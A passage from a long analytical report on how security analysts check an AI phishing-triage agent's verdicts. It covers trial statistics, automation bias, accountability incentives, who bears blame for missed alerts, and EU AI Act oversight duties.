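With an agent that is right 80% of the time, precision still rose to 88%, but recall fell from 79% to 70%. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono puts the fall at 4 points and describes it as not statistically significant (p = 0.50). This doesn't support Bono's inference that productivity rose without reducing protection, because an estimate of −4 points with that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of roughly 15 points to a gain of roughly 8. That interval is far too wide to answer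 one of the trial's stated questions, which was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points.

The adjustment for experience is also larger than expected. Recall was 8 to 9 points higher among analysts with less than a year's experience, who made up 20% of the informed group and 31% of the control group. That imbalance alone would explain about one point of the nine-point gap.

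### What happened to the agent's mistakes

The informed group's answers on the full queue show what analysts do when the agent is wrong.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, informed group | Wrong answers, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

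The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how hard the emails were for people working alone. The differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. A correct "not malicious" verdict prevented many false alarms, and a wrong one made analysts much more likely to miss an attack.

The verdict mainly changed the analysts' willingness to call an email malicious. On emails the agent had called harmless, the signal-detection criterion c was −0.3 in the control group and 0.5 in the informed group, while sensitivity d′ was 1.3 and 1.2. In the trial's mix of 19 harmless emails to one attack, the informed group avoided about 14 false alarms for each additional attack it missed. That trade-off was worthwhile under the pay scheme, which treated a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, but would not be for an organisation that treats a miss as 50 times as bad.

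Each person saw only one planted miss, so the 46% and 17% correspond to roughly 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the prevalence effect, rather than the wrong verdict, could account for part of it. The informed group always saw the planted miss among the last 20 emails, after a run of mostly malicious ones, and it was the only attack left. In the control group it could appear anywhere. The sorted-only group read the emails in the same order as the informed group but without verdicts, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of the verdict, but Bono doesn't report the sorted-only group's error rates.

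#### Wrong "malicious" verdicts

Informed analysts accepted 54% of the planted false alarms, and the control group called the same emails malicious 48% of the time. Bono concludes from this that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. But with one planted false alarm per person, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −13 to +25 points, so the trial could have missed a large effect of the verdict.

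Bono also notes that the informed group spent about 50% longer than the control group on each malicious email, which suggests that they were investigating rather than simply agreeing. However, four of the five malicious emails were among the first five they read, when they were still getting used to the task. The sorted-only group's reading times would show how much of the difference came from this, but Bono doesn't report those either.

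This pattern is roughly the reverse of the one in the marking experiment and also differs from the radiologists' automation neglect. The phishing analysts had a stronger reason to defer to the agent, because they knew its accuracy and earned more by working quickly.

### Whether to read what the agent closes

Bono argues that analysts should not read the emails the agent judges harmless, because they will probably agree with it anyway. The trial's figures don't support this for an agent with 80% recall.

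Of 100 malicious emails, such an agent would flag 80 and close the other 20. Analysts would confirm 88% of the flagged emails, giving a recall of 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70. If analysts also read the closed emails with the verdicts showing, they would catch 54% of them, which would add 0.20 × 0.54 = 0.11, bring recall to 0.81 and cut missed attacks from 30 to 19. If they read the closed emails without verdicts, and as accurately as the control group, they would catch 83% of them, which would bring recall to about 0.87 and cut missed attacks to 13.

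Reading the closed emails takes most of the time, though. The table labels the reading times as seconds, which can't be right because analysts would have read 25 emails and their files in under a minute. Minutes fit the totals, since five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 take 50 minutes, and the table gives 50.5 for the informed group's whole queue.

For 1,000 reports of which 118 are malicious, the share in Bono's sample, the error rates and reading times give the following results.

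| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 97 | 21 | 312 | 39 |
| Resolve-benign rule | 83 | 35 | 13 | 5 |
| Analysts also read closed emails, verdicts shown | 96 | 22 | 133 | 32 |
| Analysts also read closed emails, verdicts hidden | 103 | 15 | 313 | 40 |

Reading the closed emails with verdicts shown takes about 27 extra hours and catches about 13 more attacks, or one for every two hours. Hiding the verdicts takes 8 more hours and catches 7 more attacks, but adds 180 false alarms. The first row implies a recall of 82% for analysts without AI, slightly above the 79% in the paper's summary.

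The best choice depends on how many false alarms are as harmful as one missed attack. Leaving reading time aside, the resolve-benign rule does the least harm if that number is below about nine. Above that, it is better to read the closed emails with verdicts shown, and above about 26, with verdicts hidden. At 50, the resolve-benign rule would do more harm than having no agent, but it also saves 34 hours per 1,000 reports. If analysts could use those hours to catch more than 14 equally serious attacks elsewhere, closing the emails unread would still be the right choice.

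Employees have usually not fallen for the emails they report, so a single miss may be less serious. But the same email may also have reached colleagues who haven't noticed anything wrong. According to cristinadagamah, another Microsoft tool uses the agent's output to find similar threats and propose a response, so wrongly closing a report could leave copies of an attack in other inboxes.

#### Why the calculation may be too favourable to reading

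The planted misses were probably easier to spot than real ones, because the agent had classified all of those emails as malicious before Bono changed the verdicts. Emails that the agent really misses may look more convincing to people too. If so, analysts would catch fewer than 54% of real misses, or fewer than 83% with verdicts hidden.

Attacks would also be rarer, which could strengthen the prevalence effect. In the example above, about 2.7% of the closed emails would be malicious, compared with 5% in the trial. But a SOC that rewarded accuracy more than speed might get better results than the trial did.

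A better agent would strengthen the case for closure. If the agent's recall were about 93%, the resolve-benign rule would match the control group's overall recall of 82%. If it were 95%, the rule would give an overall recall of about 84%, and reading the closed emails with verdicts shown would add less than 3 points. Bono's expectation that the agent will improve is plausible, but a SOC would need to measure the agent's recall on its own email before relying on any improvement.

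The rule could also bias what the agent learns. According to Microsoft's documentation, analysts can correct a verdict and have the agent apply the correction to similar emails. Analysts who see only the emails the agent flags as malicious can correct its false alarms but not its misses. Their feedback would then mostly teach the agent to close more emails, perhaps including some malicious ones.

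### Related studies and later claims

No one appears to have published a replication of the trial, or a live study of the agent that counts both kinds of error. The nearest experiment, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), was smaller and asked 34 non-experts to judge three emails alone and three with help from Llama 2 7B, a small language model. As in the phishing trial, the help reduced false alarms. People accepted the model's answers more readily when the answers sounded certain, which improved their decisions when the answers were right but increased their errors when the answers were wrong.

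In a second task, 24 people with a computing background looked for intrusions in network data, first unaided and then with help from GPT-4. GPT-4 was instructed to treat every event as potentially malicious unless there was convincing evidence otherwise. People missed fewer intrusions with its help, though practice may account for some of the improvement because everyone did the unaided part first. The two tasks still suggest that the errors a person avoids depend partly on whether the assistant tends to flag events or dismiss them.

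*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from live work with a different tool. It describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two researchers worked as analysts and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Other analysts could use the assistant on real alerts during the last four months. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time compared with how long they said manual work took. The assistant could not close alerts. The researchers found that analysts used it more when its evidence was easy to check.

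However, reuse does not measure accuracy. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, an analyst who checks every report and one who copies every report could both have a reuse rate of at least 90%. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each did when the assistant was wrong. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described becoming less concerned about false alarms and more concerned about attacks they might miss by relying too much on language models.

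Microsoft's later descriptions of the trial overstate its results. Microsoft (2026) calls it "independent" and reports that analysts using the agent "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails", but omits that the figure was per minute of analyst time. The control group found about 80% of the malicious emails, so analysts using the agent could not have found 6.5 times as many. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) makes a similar claim about the agent itself. The 2026 announcement also claims that triage was up to 78% faster, a figure that does not appear in Bono's paper. It adds that the agent saves one hospital network more than 200 hours a month, but does not report how many attacks the agent wrongly closed there.

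Microsoft has since renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some identity and cloud alerts. According to Microsoft's documentation, it closes these under the same rule. Some of them warn that an attacker may have taken over an account by trying common passwords on many users. Wrongly closing such an alert could leave the intruder logged in. The trial tested only reported emails, so it provides no estimate of how often this would happen. Analysts also can't yet teach the agent from its mistakes on these alerts, because it accepts feedback only on email and collaboration alerts.

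## How being held to account changes checking

The phishing trial's pay scheme gave analysts a reason to agree with the agent. At work, what analysts expect to explain, and to whom, may influence them in the same way. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, being prepared to explain what one did. Two analysts with the same obligations can check differently because only one expects questions.

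### What a person expects to justify

A SOC can judge its analysts on outcomes, care, speed, or how often they agree with the machine. Judging them on outcomes penalises bad luck. Suppose an analyst closes 1,000 alerts that each have a 1% chance of being an attack. Every closure is correct under the earlier 2% threshold, but about ten attacks get through, and a manager who looked only at outcomes would count each one as a failure.

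A manager judging care would check whether the analyst ran the searches that each alert called for. This is fairer, but analysts may start running searches for the record without thinking about the results. Judging analysts on speed gives them a reason to skip searches.

Agreement with the machine is the worst of the four measures. Like the reuse rate at the university SOC, it doesn't show whether an analyst checked a verdict or just copied it, and an analyst who corrects the machine's errors would score lower than one who accepts every verdict unread.

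Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and didn't know who their audience would be. People who find out afterwards can only defend the decision they have already made, and people who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it. Analysts who know that their manager trusts the machine can therefore just go along with the machine.

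Wilkins points out that most analysts know who their manager is. A SOC could still randomly choose a colleague who hasn't seen the machine's verdict to question analysts about some of their decisions.

### Experiments with automated aids

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because an automated aid didn't report it, and a commission error when they follow the aid without checking it or despite evidence that it is wrong. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced both.

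Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a related experiment that shows how common these errors can be without added accountability. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that their other instruments were always right.

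On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable when the true figure was 94%, but underestimating it evidently didn't make them check it.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But based on the published averages, they responded correctly to only about 5.6 of the 12 events where the aid failed, compared with 11.8 for the others. A manager who held people accountable only for their total score would reward the group that caught fewer than half of the aid's errors.

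#### Later results

The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-style accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights that included automation failures. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. In a post hoc analysis, pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports a similar link in students and commercial pilots, though its pilot experiment may be the same one.

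This link doesn't prove that feeling accountable made the pilots check, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so a researcher's instruction may have added little to their sense of accountability. The same could be true of experienced SOC analysts, whereas students in a laboratory aren't used to having to explain themselves.

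*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. That would happen if accountable students relied more on their own judgement, because the aid's mistakes would then affect their answers less.

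The earlier research Wilkins found covered only these kinds of supervisory tasks, with a researcher present as an authority figure. To test accountability without an authority figure present, Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-management game with a computer agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. León, Chiou and Wilkins apparently describe the same experiment in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*. They specify that the first group expected to justify its decision strategy, so the experiment tested accountability for the care people took in deciding rather than for outcomes.

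The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures: how much the players shared, their own scores and the agent's scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or how hard they found the work. The control group believed that nobody was collecting data, which may also have made the game seem pointless and could account for some of the difference. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone caught a machine's errors. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long such effects last, so an analyst who checks carefully in the week after an audit may not do so three months later.

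### When flagging an error takes more work

Accountability often comes with paperwork. An analyst may be able to close an alert with one click but have to write a report to escalate it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a small version of this imbalance on 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a number for a particular year and type of emission, labelled as an AI's answer, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these answers themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same reports.

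They randomly varied three things:

- whether people who flagged an error also had to enter the correct value
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned

They measured performance on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

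People who had to enter a correct value flagged fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra effort. But the participants who had to enter a value also changed fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028). The difference in accuracy was not significant after Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. Their abstract mentions the first effect but not that overall accuracy was no lower.

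Accuracy rose, so the extra work must have prevented more wrong flags than right ones. Looking for the correct value may have shown some people that the AI's figure was right. In a SOC, requiring evidence for an escalation could likewise stop analysts from escalating on a mistaken hunch. The requirement would still do more harm than good if it also stopped some correct escalations and a missed attack was 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

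Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group flags, so that flagging creates no extra work for the person flagging. Tiered SOCs already divide the work somewhat like this. They could go further by having the software fill in the escalation report.

#### Bonuses and ability

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to either kind of error. It averaged only 7.5 pence per person offered it, and people who didn't expect to finish in the top tenth had little reason to try for it. Nobody had to explain their decisions or risk losing anything, so this is weak evidence about workplaces where someone could lose their job for missing an attack. But paying radiologists for accuracy in the chest X-ray experiment made no significant difference either.

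Some errors were also too difficult to catch even with extra effort. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or type of emission. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Holding analysts accountable would probably do as little to help them spot attacks they lack the training to recognise.

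#### People who distrust AI

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. People with more negative attitudes accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how closely people checked.

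This doesn't mean a SOC should hire people who distrust AI, because the sceptics also changed more correct suggestions. The experiment also favoured people who flagged a lot. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so flagging all of them would have been right 57% of the time, and accepting all of them 43%.

Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of the machine's errors and changes 20% of its correct answers, while an enthusiast catches 60% and changes 10%.

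| Share of the machine's answers that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 57%, as in the experiment | 80% | 73% |
| 5% | 80% | 89% |

With a better machine, the enthusiast is more accurate than the sceptic. In 100 verdicts, the sceptic would catch one more error but wrongly change nine or ten more correct answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting an error is at least about ten times as bad as changing a correct answer.

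### The cost of disagreeing

An analyst who doubts a machine's verdict also has to consider what will happen if the doubt turns out to be wrong. Suppose the machine labels an alert harmless and the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that it is an attack. Closing the alert means agreeing with the machine, and escalating it means overriding it. Escalating is the safer choice for the analyst when

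chance of an attack > w / (w + m),

where w is the expected penalty for escalating a harmless alert and m is the expected penalty for closing a real attack. This is the earlier rule for deciding when to act, with the organisation's costs replaced by the analyst's.

| What brings a penalty | Penalty for closing an attack | Penalty for escalating a harmless alert | Escalating is safer above |
|---|---|---|---|
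| Both errors, in proportion to their cost | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Both errors, but only 1 in 25 missed attacks comes to light | 2 on average | 1 | 33% |
| Only overrides that prove wrong | 0 | 1 | never |
| Only missed attacks | 50 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, the analyst escalates the doubtful alert, as the organisation would want. In the third row, the analyst closes it, because the analyst is not penalised for accepting a machine's error. Even an analyst who was 90% sure of an attack would do better by agreeing with the machine.

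The second row is probably more common than the third, because it requires no unfair policy. Tier 2 soon discovers that an escalated alert was harmless, while a wrongly closed attack may stay hidden for months. If only one in 25 of these attacks is discovered, the expected penalty for closing one falls from 50 to 2, and the analyst closes every alert with less than a 33% chance of being an attack. Management could restore the 2% threshold by cutting the penalty for a wrong escalation to one twenty-fifth. It could also judge how carefully the analyst checked each alert before closing it, since a supervisor can assess the analyst's searches without knowing whether the alert was an attack.

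The effect reverses when the machine labels an alert malicious, because overriding it then means closing the alert. An analyst penalized only for wrong overrides will accept both the machine's false alarms and its missed attacks, so both interception rates fall. Penalizing only missed attacks will instead lead the analyst to question every "harmless" verdict but no "malicious" one.

These predictions follow from the assumption that analysts protect themselves, and none of the accountability experiments varied the penalty for a wrong override among working triage staff. The phishing trial used professional analysts, but they all worked under the same pay scheme, so it can't separate the effect of the scheme from that of the verdicts.

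Other research gives indirect evidence that people check AI advice more carefully when they have a stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews ten studies that found automation bias. Seven used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something outside their normal work. The other three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker bias, and four further studies that did the same found none. The survey suggests that many participants elsewhere had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But experts also know more about the task, which could explain the difference even if incentives had no effect.

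*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. It defines automation bias as switching from an initial answer to the AI's wrong answer. The rate was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among the public. People in both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. So agreeing with the AI isn't always the easy choice, at least when people have already given an answer and face no penalty for disagreeing.

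### Escalating to avoid blame

If an organisation punishes only missed attacks, tier 1 analysts protect themselves best by escalating everything. This defensive escalation can leave the organisation worse off.

In the running example, the analyst escalates 126 of the 585 alerts, including 81 of the 90 real attacks. Suppose those 126 take up 80% of tier 2's time, so that it could handle about 157. If tier 1 instead escalates all 585, nobody can blame it for missing an attack, but tier 2 has time for only about a quarter of the alerts. If tier 2 chose alerts at random, it would read about 24 of the 90 attacks instead of 81.

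Even if tier 1 escalates only one in 20 of the alerts it would otherwise close, tier 2's utilisation rises from 80% to about 95%. The average wait would then more than quadruple, by the earlier formula for a single queue. The extra escalations could still be worth the delay if they were the most suspicious of the closed alerts and included several of the nine missed attacks. But an analyst who escalates mainly to avoid blame has less reason to choose them carefully or to tell tier 2 which ones look most serious.

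AI advice might push analysts the other way. In triage, escalating is often how an analyst says "I'm not sure". According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. An analyst who sees a confident AI verdict may therefore close a doubtful alert they would otherwise have escalated. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on how severely the organisation treats a missed attack.

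*AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), a trial registered in January, was designed to measure both escalation and error detection in professionals. About 790 managers in human resources and finance would review drafts containing planted errors. The managers would see the same drafts, presented as the work of an AI tool, a human employee or an "AI employee". The registry entry gives no results. The design varies who supposedly wrote the drafts but not the penalty for missing an error, so it would not test whether fear of blame makes people escalate more.

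## Who is responsible when a harm is missed

Fear of blame can change how analysts work whether or not they would deserve it. It is hard to say who does deserve it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, distinguish four, based on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Causal responsibility is having helped to bring about an outcome.
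- Role responsibility is having the duties that come with a job.
- Moral responsibility is deserving blame or praise.
- Legal responsibility is being liable to punishment, a court order or a demand for compensation.

### One missed alert

Suppose a hospital's SOC uses a language-model agent to investigate alerts. An alert reports a new administrator account. The agent searches the wrong machine, finds nothing, and labels the alert "benign" with a low risk score. The score is below the cut-off the manager set for a second reading, so only one analyst sees the alert. The team's target allows 90 seconds for each low-risk alert. The analyst reads the agent's summary and closes the alert. An intruder then uses the account to copy patients' records.

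| | Causal contribution | Duty of the role | Moral blame | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built an agent that treats an empty search as reassuring | Test the agent and tell buyers its limits | Strong if it hid a known fault | Depends on the contract and product law |
| Manager | Set the cut-off that ruled out a second reading | Choose cut-offs by risk and check what they miss | Strong if the manager ignored warnings | Usually falls on the employer |
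| Analyst | Closed the alert | Run the searches the alert calls for | Weak if 90 seconds was too short | Usually falls on the employer |
| Hospital | Bought the agent and funded the team | Protect patients' records | Disputed, because it acts only through people | Most likely to owe fines or compensation |

All four contributed to the harm, but that doesn't make them equally blameworthy. According to Ryan and colleagues, people generally treat a causal contribution as necessary but not sufficient for moral blame. But the law can hold an employer liable for an employee's mistake even if the employer didn't contribute to it.

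Even causal responsibility can be hard to assign. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier model that gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes, mainly in what other people did, needed to make that person's choice decisive. Suppose two analysts both closed the alert. If one escalation would have been enough to stop the intruder, each analyst's choice was decisive, so each scores 1. If the hospital acts only when both escalate, neither could have changed the outcome alone, so each scores ½. The scores in the first case add up to 2, so one person's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

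Duties can also be left unassigned before anyone makes a mistake. If the developer replaces the model behind the agent, the hospital may assume the developer has tested it on hospital alerts, while the developer assumes the hospital will. Ryan and colleagues propose mapping in advance who is responsible for each task, and looking for duties that are assigned to nobody, assigned to two people, or never explained to the person who has them.

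### The moral crumple zone

The analyst is easy to blame because the closed alert shows their name but not the cut-off or the 90-second target. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the system, and the technology then appears sound.

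One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in one of the main tanks, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission said that without human failures the accident would have been minor. But the plant's designers had given the operators misleading information, and its managers had ignored repeated problems with the filter that clogged and set off the accident.

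Certification rules can have a similar effect. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly to a stall. All 228 people on board died. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, under those rules only the pilot can have failed. The developer of a triage agent could similarly defend it by pointing out that a person made the final decision.

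Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands too quickly. The machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. An analyst might therefore be treated more fairly if the breach stays out of the news until investigators have finished.

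Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. At U.S. Bank, for example, the penalties for suppressed alerts fell on the bank and a senior officer, not on the investigators.

### When blame is fair

Ryan and colleagues point out that blame is usually appropriate only when someone is at fault, although the law can impose liability without fault. Four conditions should hold for the analyst to be at fault.

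The analyst is responsible for a missed harm only if they knew something was wrong or had good reason to find out. They had little reason to suspect a mistake if the agent's summary read "no related activity" without naming the machine the agent had searched, but they should have noticed if the summary named the wrong machine.

The analyst must also have had enough time to check. If a proper search takes ten minutes and the target is 90 seconds, the analyst can meet the target only by skipping the search. An analyst who knows this has a duty to tell the manager, who then takes on most of the responsibility for the target.

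The analyst also needs authority. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which people have a duty but lack the power to carry it out. An analyst who isn't allowed to disable an account, and whose escalations tier 2 routinely rejects, is close to that position.

Finally, the analyst must have had a real chance to change the outcome. If the intruder had copied the records before the alert reached the analyst, even a careful review could not have prevented the theft. The analyst could still deserve criticism for reviewing the alert carelessly, but should not be blamed for the theft.

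The hospital could check whether the analyst could reasonably have done better by giving the same alert to several colleagues, mixed in with other alerts and with the same time limit. If most of them also close it, it would be unfair to punish the analyst who happened to receive it. In the phishing trial, 46% of the analysts who saw the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdict on an attack accepted it, so a SOC with a similar setup should expect that mistake. But a common mistake can still deserve blame, for example if a whole team skips a search that it has time to run.

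The same conditions can make the manager more blameworthy than the analyst. Suppose the manager had seen a report of attacks just below the cut-off, had months to respond and could have lowered the cut-off without approval. The manager never saw the missed alert, but had more knowledge, time and authority than the analyst who closed it.

### The case for a named decision-maker

Spreading responsibility across a whole system can also leave faults unfixed. Ryan and colleagues describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible. The developer can blame the hospital's settings, the manager can blame the budget and the analyst can blame the agent, and each may be partly right.

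Making a named person responsible makes this less likely. Someone has to be able to answer questions, stop an unsafe system and put things right. Under American aviation rules, that person is the pilot in command, who is "directly responsible for, and... the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. Elish objects that control has spread to machines and their designers while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. But she accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because society can't hold machines accountable in the same way.

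Ryan and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, which they attribute to Munch, that a gap in responsibility can be good because it spares people unfair blame and the burden of deciding. They oppose leaving such gaps because unclear duties can expose people to unfair blame, and because an organisation that doesn't know who was responsible for what will find it harder to prevent the next accident. They favour a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear of blame.

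There is a strong case for naming someone as responsible, but that person need not always be the analyst. The hospital could make one person responsible for the cut-off, another for testing the agent, and the analyst for decisions made within those limits. Ryan and colleagues cite Thompson, who described the problem of many hands and proposed giving conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. In a SOC, the manager who has to keep the queue short would then not decide alone which alerts can go without a second reading.

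### How much the person determines

A person can have the final say on paper and almost never change what the machine would have done. Douer and Meyer measure this as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known:

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Here Y is the machine's verdict and Z is the action taken. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p,

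H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. H(Z | Y) is the average entropy of the action once the verdict is known.

Suppose a machine labels 50 of 100 alerts malicious and 50 benign. An analyst has the final say and reverses five verdicts of each kind. The analyst therefore escalates 50 alerts, so the entropy of the analyst's decisions, H(Z), is 1 bit. Knowing the machine's verdict would let someone predict the analyst's decision 90% of the time, which reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits. The analyst's responsibility is the remaining entropy divided by H(Z), or 47%.

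| What the analyst does | Agreement with the machine | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Reverses 1 verdict in 100 | 99% | 8% |
| Reverses 1 verdict in 10 | 90% | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 100% |
| Reverses every verdict | 0% | 0% |

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system that classifies targets, with a human operator who makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator behaves rationally and has different information from the machine. The operator's responsibility fell below 20% when the machine's ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) was more than twice the operator's, and was close to zero when it was more than three times the operator's. They conclude that keeping a human "in the loop" doesn't guarantee meaningful control.

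*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested a model's predictions of human responsibility in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with a machine's help. The predictions correlated strongly with people's actual influence on the decisions and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine. They relied on the machine less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal under the model.

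#### What the measure leaves out

The coin-tosser in the table scores highest because the measure does not depend on whether decisions are right. Suppose the machine is wrong about ten of the 100 alerts, five of each kind. An analyst who reverses exactly those ten verdicts gets every alert right and scores 47%. Another analyst, who accepts all ten errors and reverses ten correct verdicts, gets 80 right and receives the same score.

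A low score doesn't prove that the analyst was careless, either, because careful agreement and copying can produce the same score. The reuse rate at the university SOC has the same limitation.

The measure is also an average, so it can't be used to determine who caused a particular miss. If the machine automatically closed the 50 alerts it had labeled benign and the analyst confirmed 45 of the other 50, the analyst's responsibility would be 24%. But for any attack among the closed alerts, the analyst's contribution would be zero. Douer and Meyer also acknowledge that their model ignores time and assumes that people and machines behave consistently, so it would not account for an analyst having only 90 seconds.

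The measure is most useful as a warning. If an organisation names an analyst as the decision-maker and the score is close to zero, the organisation should find out whether the machine is nearly always right or the analyst has no practical way to disagree with it.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers a different kind of measure, which better suits the manager's choice of cut-off. It defines blameworthiness by comparing the decision system that someone's action produced with the one an alternative action would have produced, then reduces the blame according to what decisions cost under each system. The reduction would therefore be smaller for a manager who skipped a cheap second reading than for one who skipped an expensive one.

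### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the provider that develops a high-risk AI system and the deployer that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must make it possible for the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system.

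According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

These duties resemble the conditions for fair blame, but neither article sets a minimum review time per case, although "necessary support" could reasonably include enough staff. The phishing trial also showed that people can miss a machine's errors even when they know it can be wrong.

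#### Which triage systems count as high-risk

Much alert triage falls outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. It also lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but under the Act's introductory recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. The hospital's agent would therefore probably not be high-risk.

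Breast-screening software is usually high-risk by another route, because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. A system that assigns alerts to analysts based on their past errors might also be high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that allocates work based on individual behaviour. A bank's fraud detector could therefore be exempt while the software that assigns its alerts to staff is not.

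None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

| Triage system | High-risk? | Duties start |
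|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Breast-screening software | Usually | 2 August 2028 |
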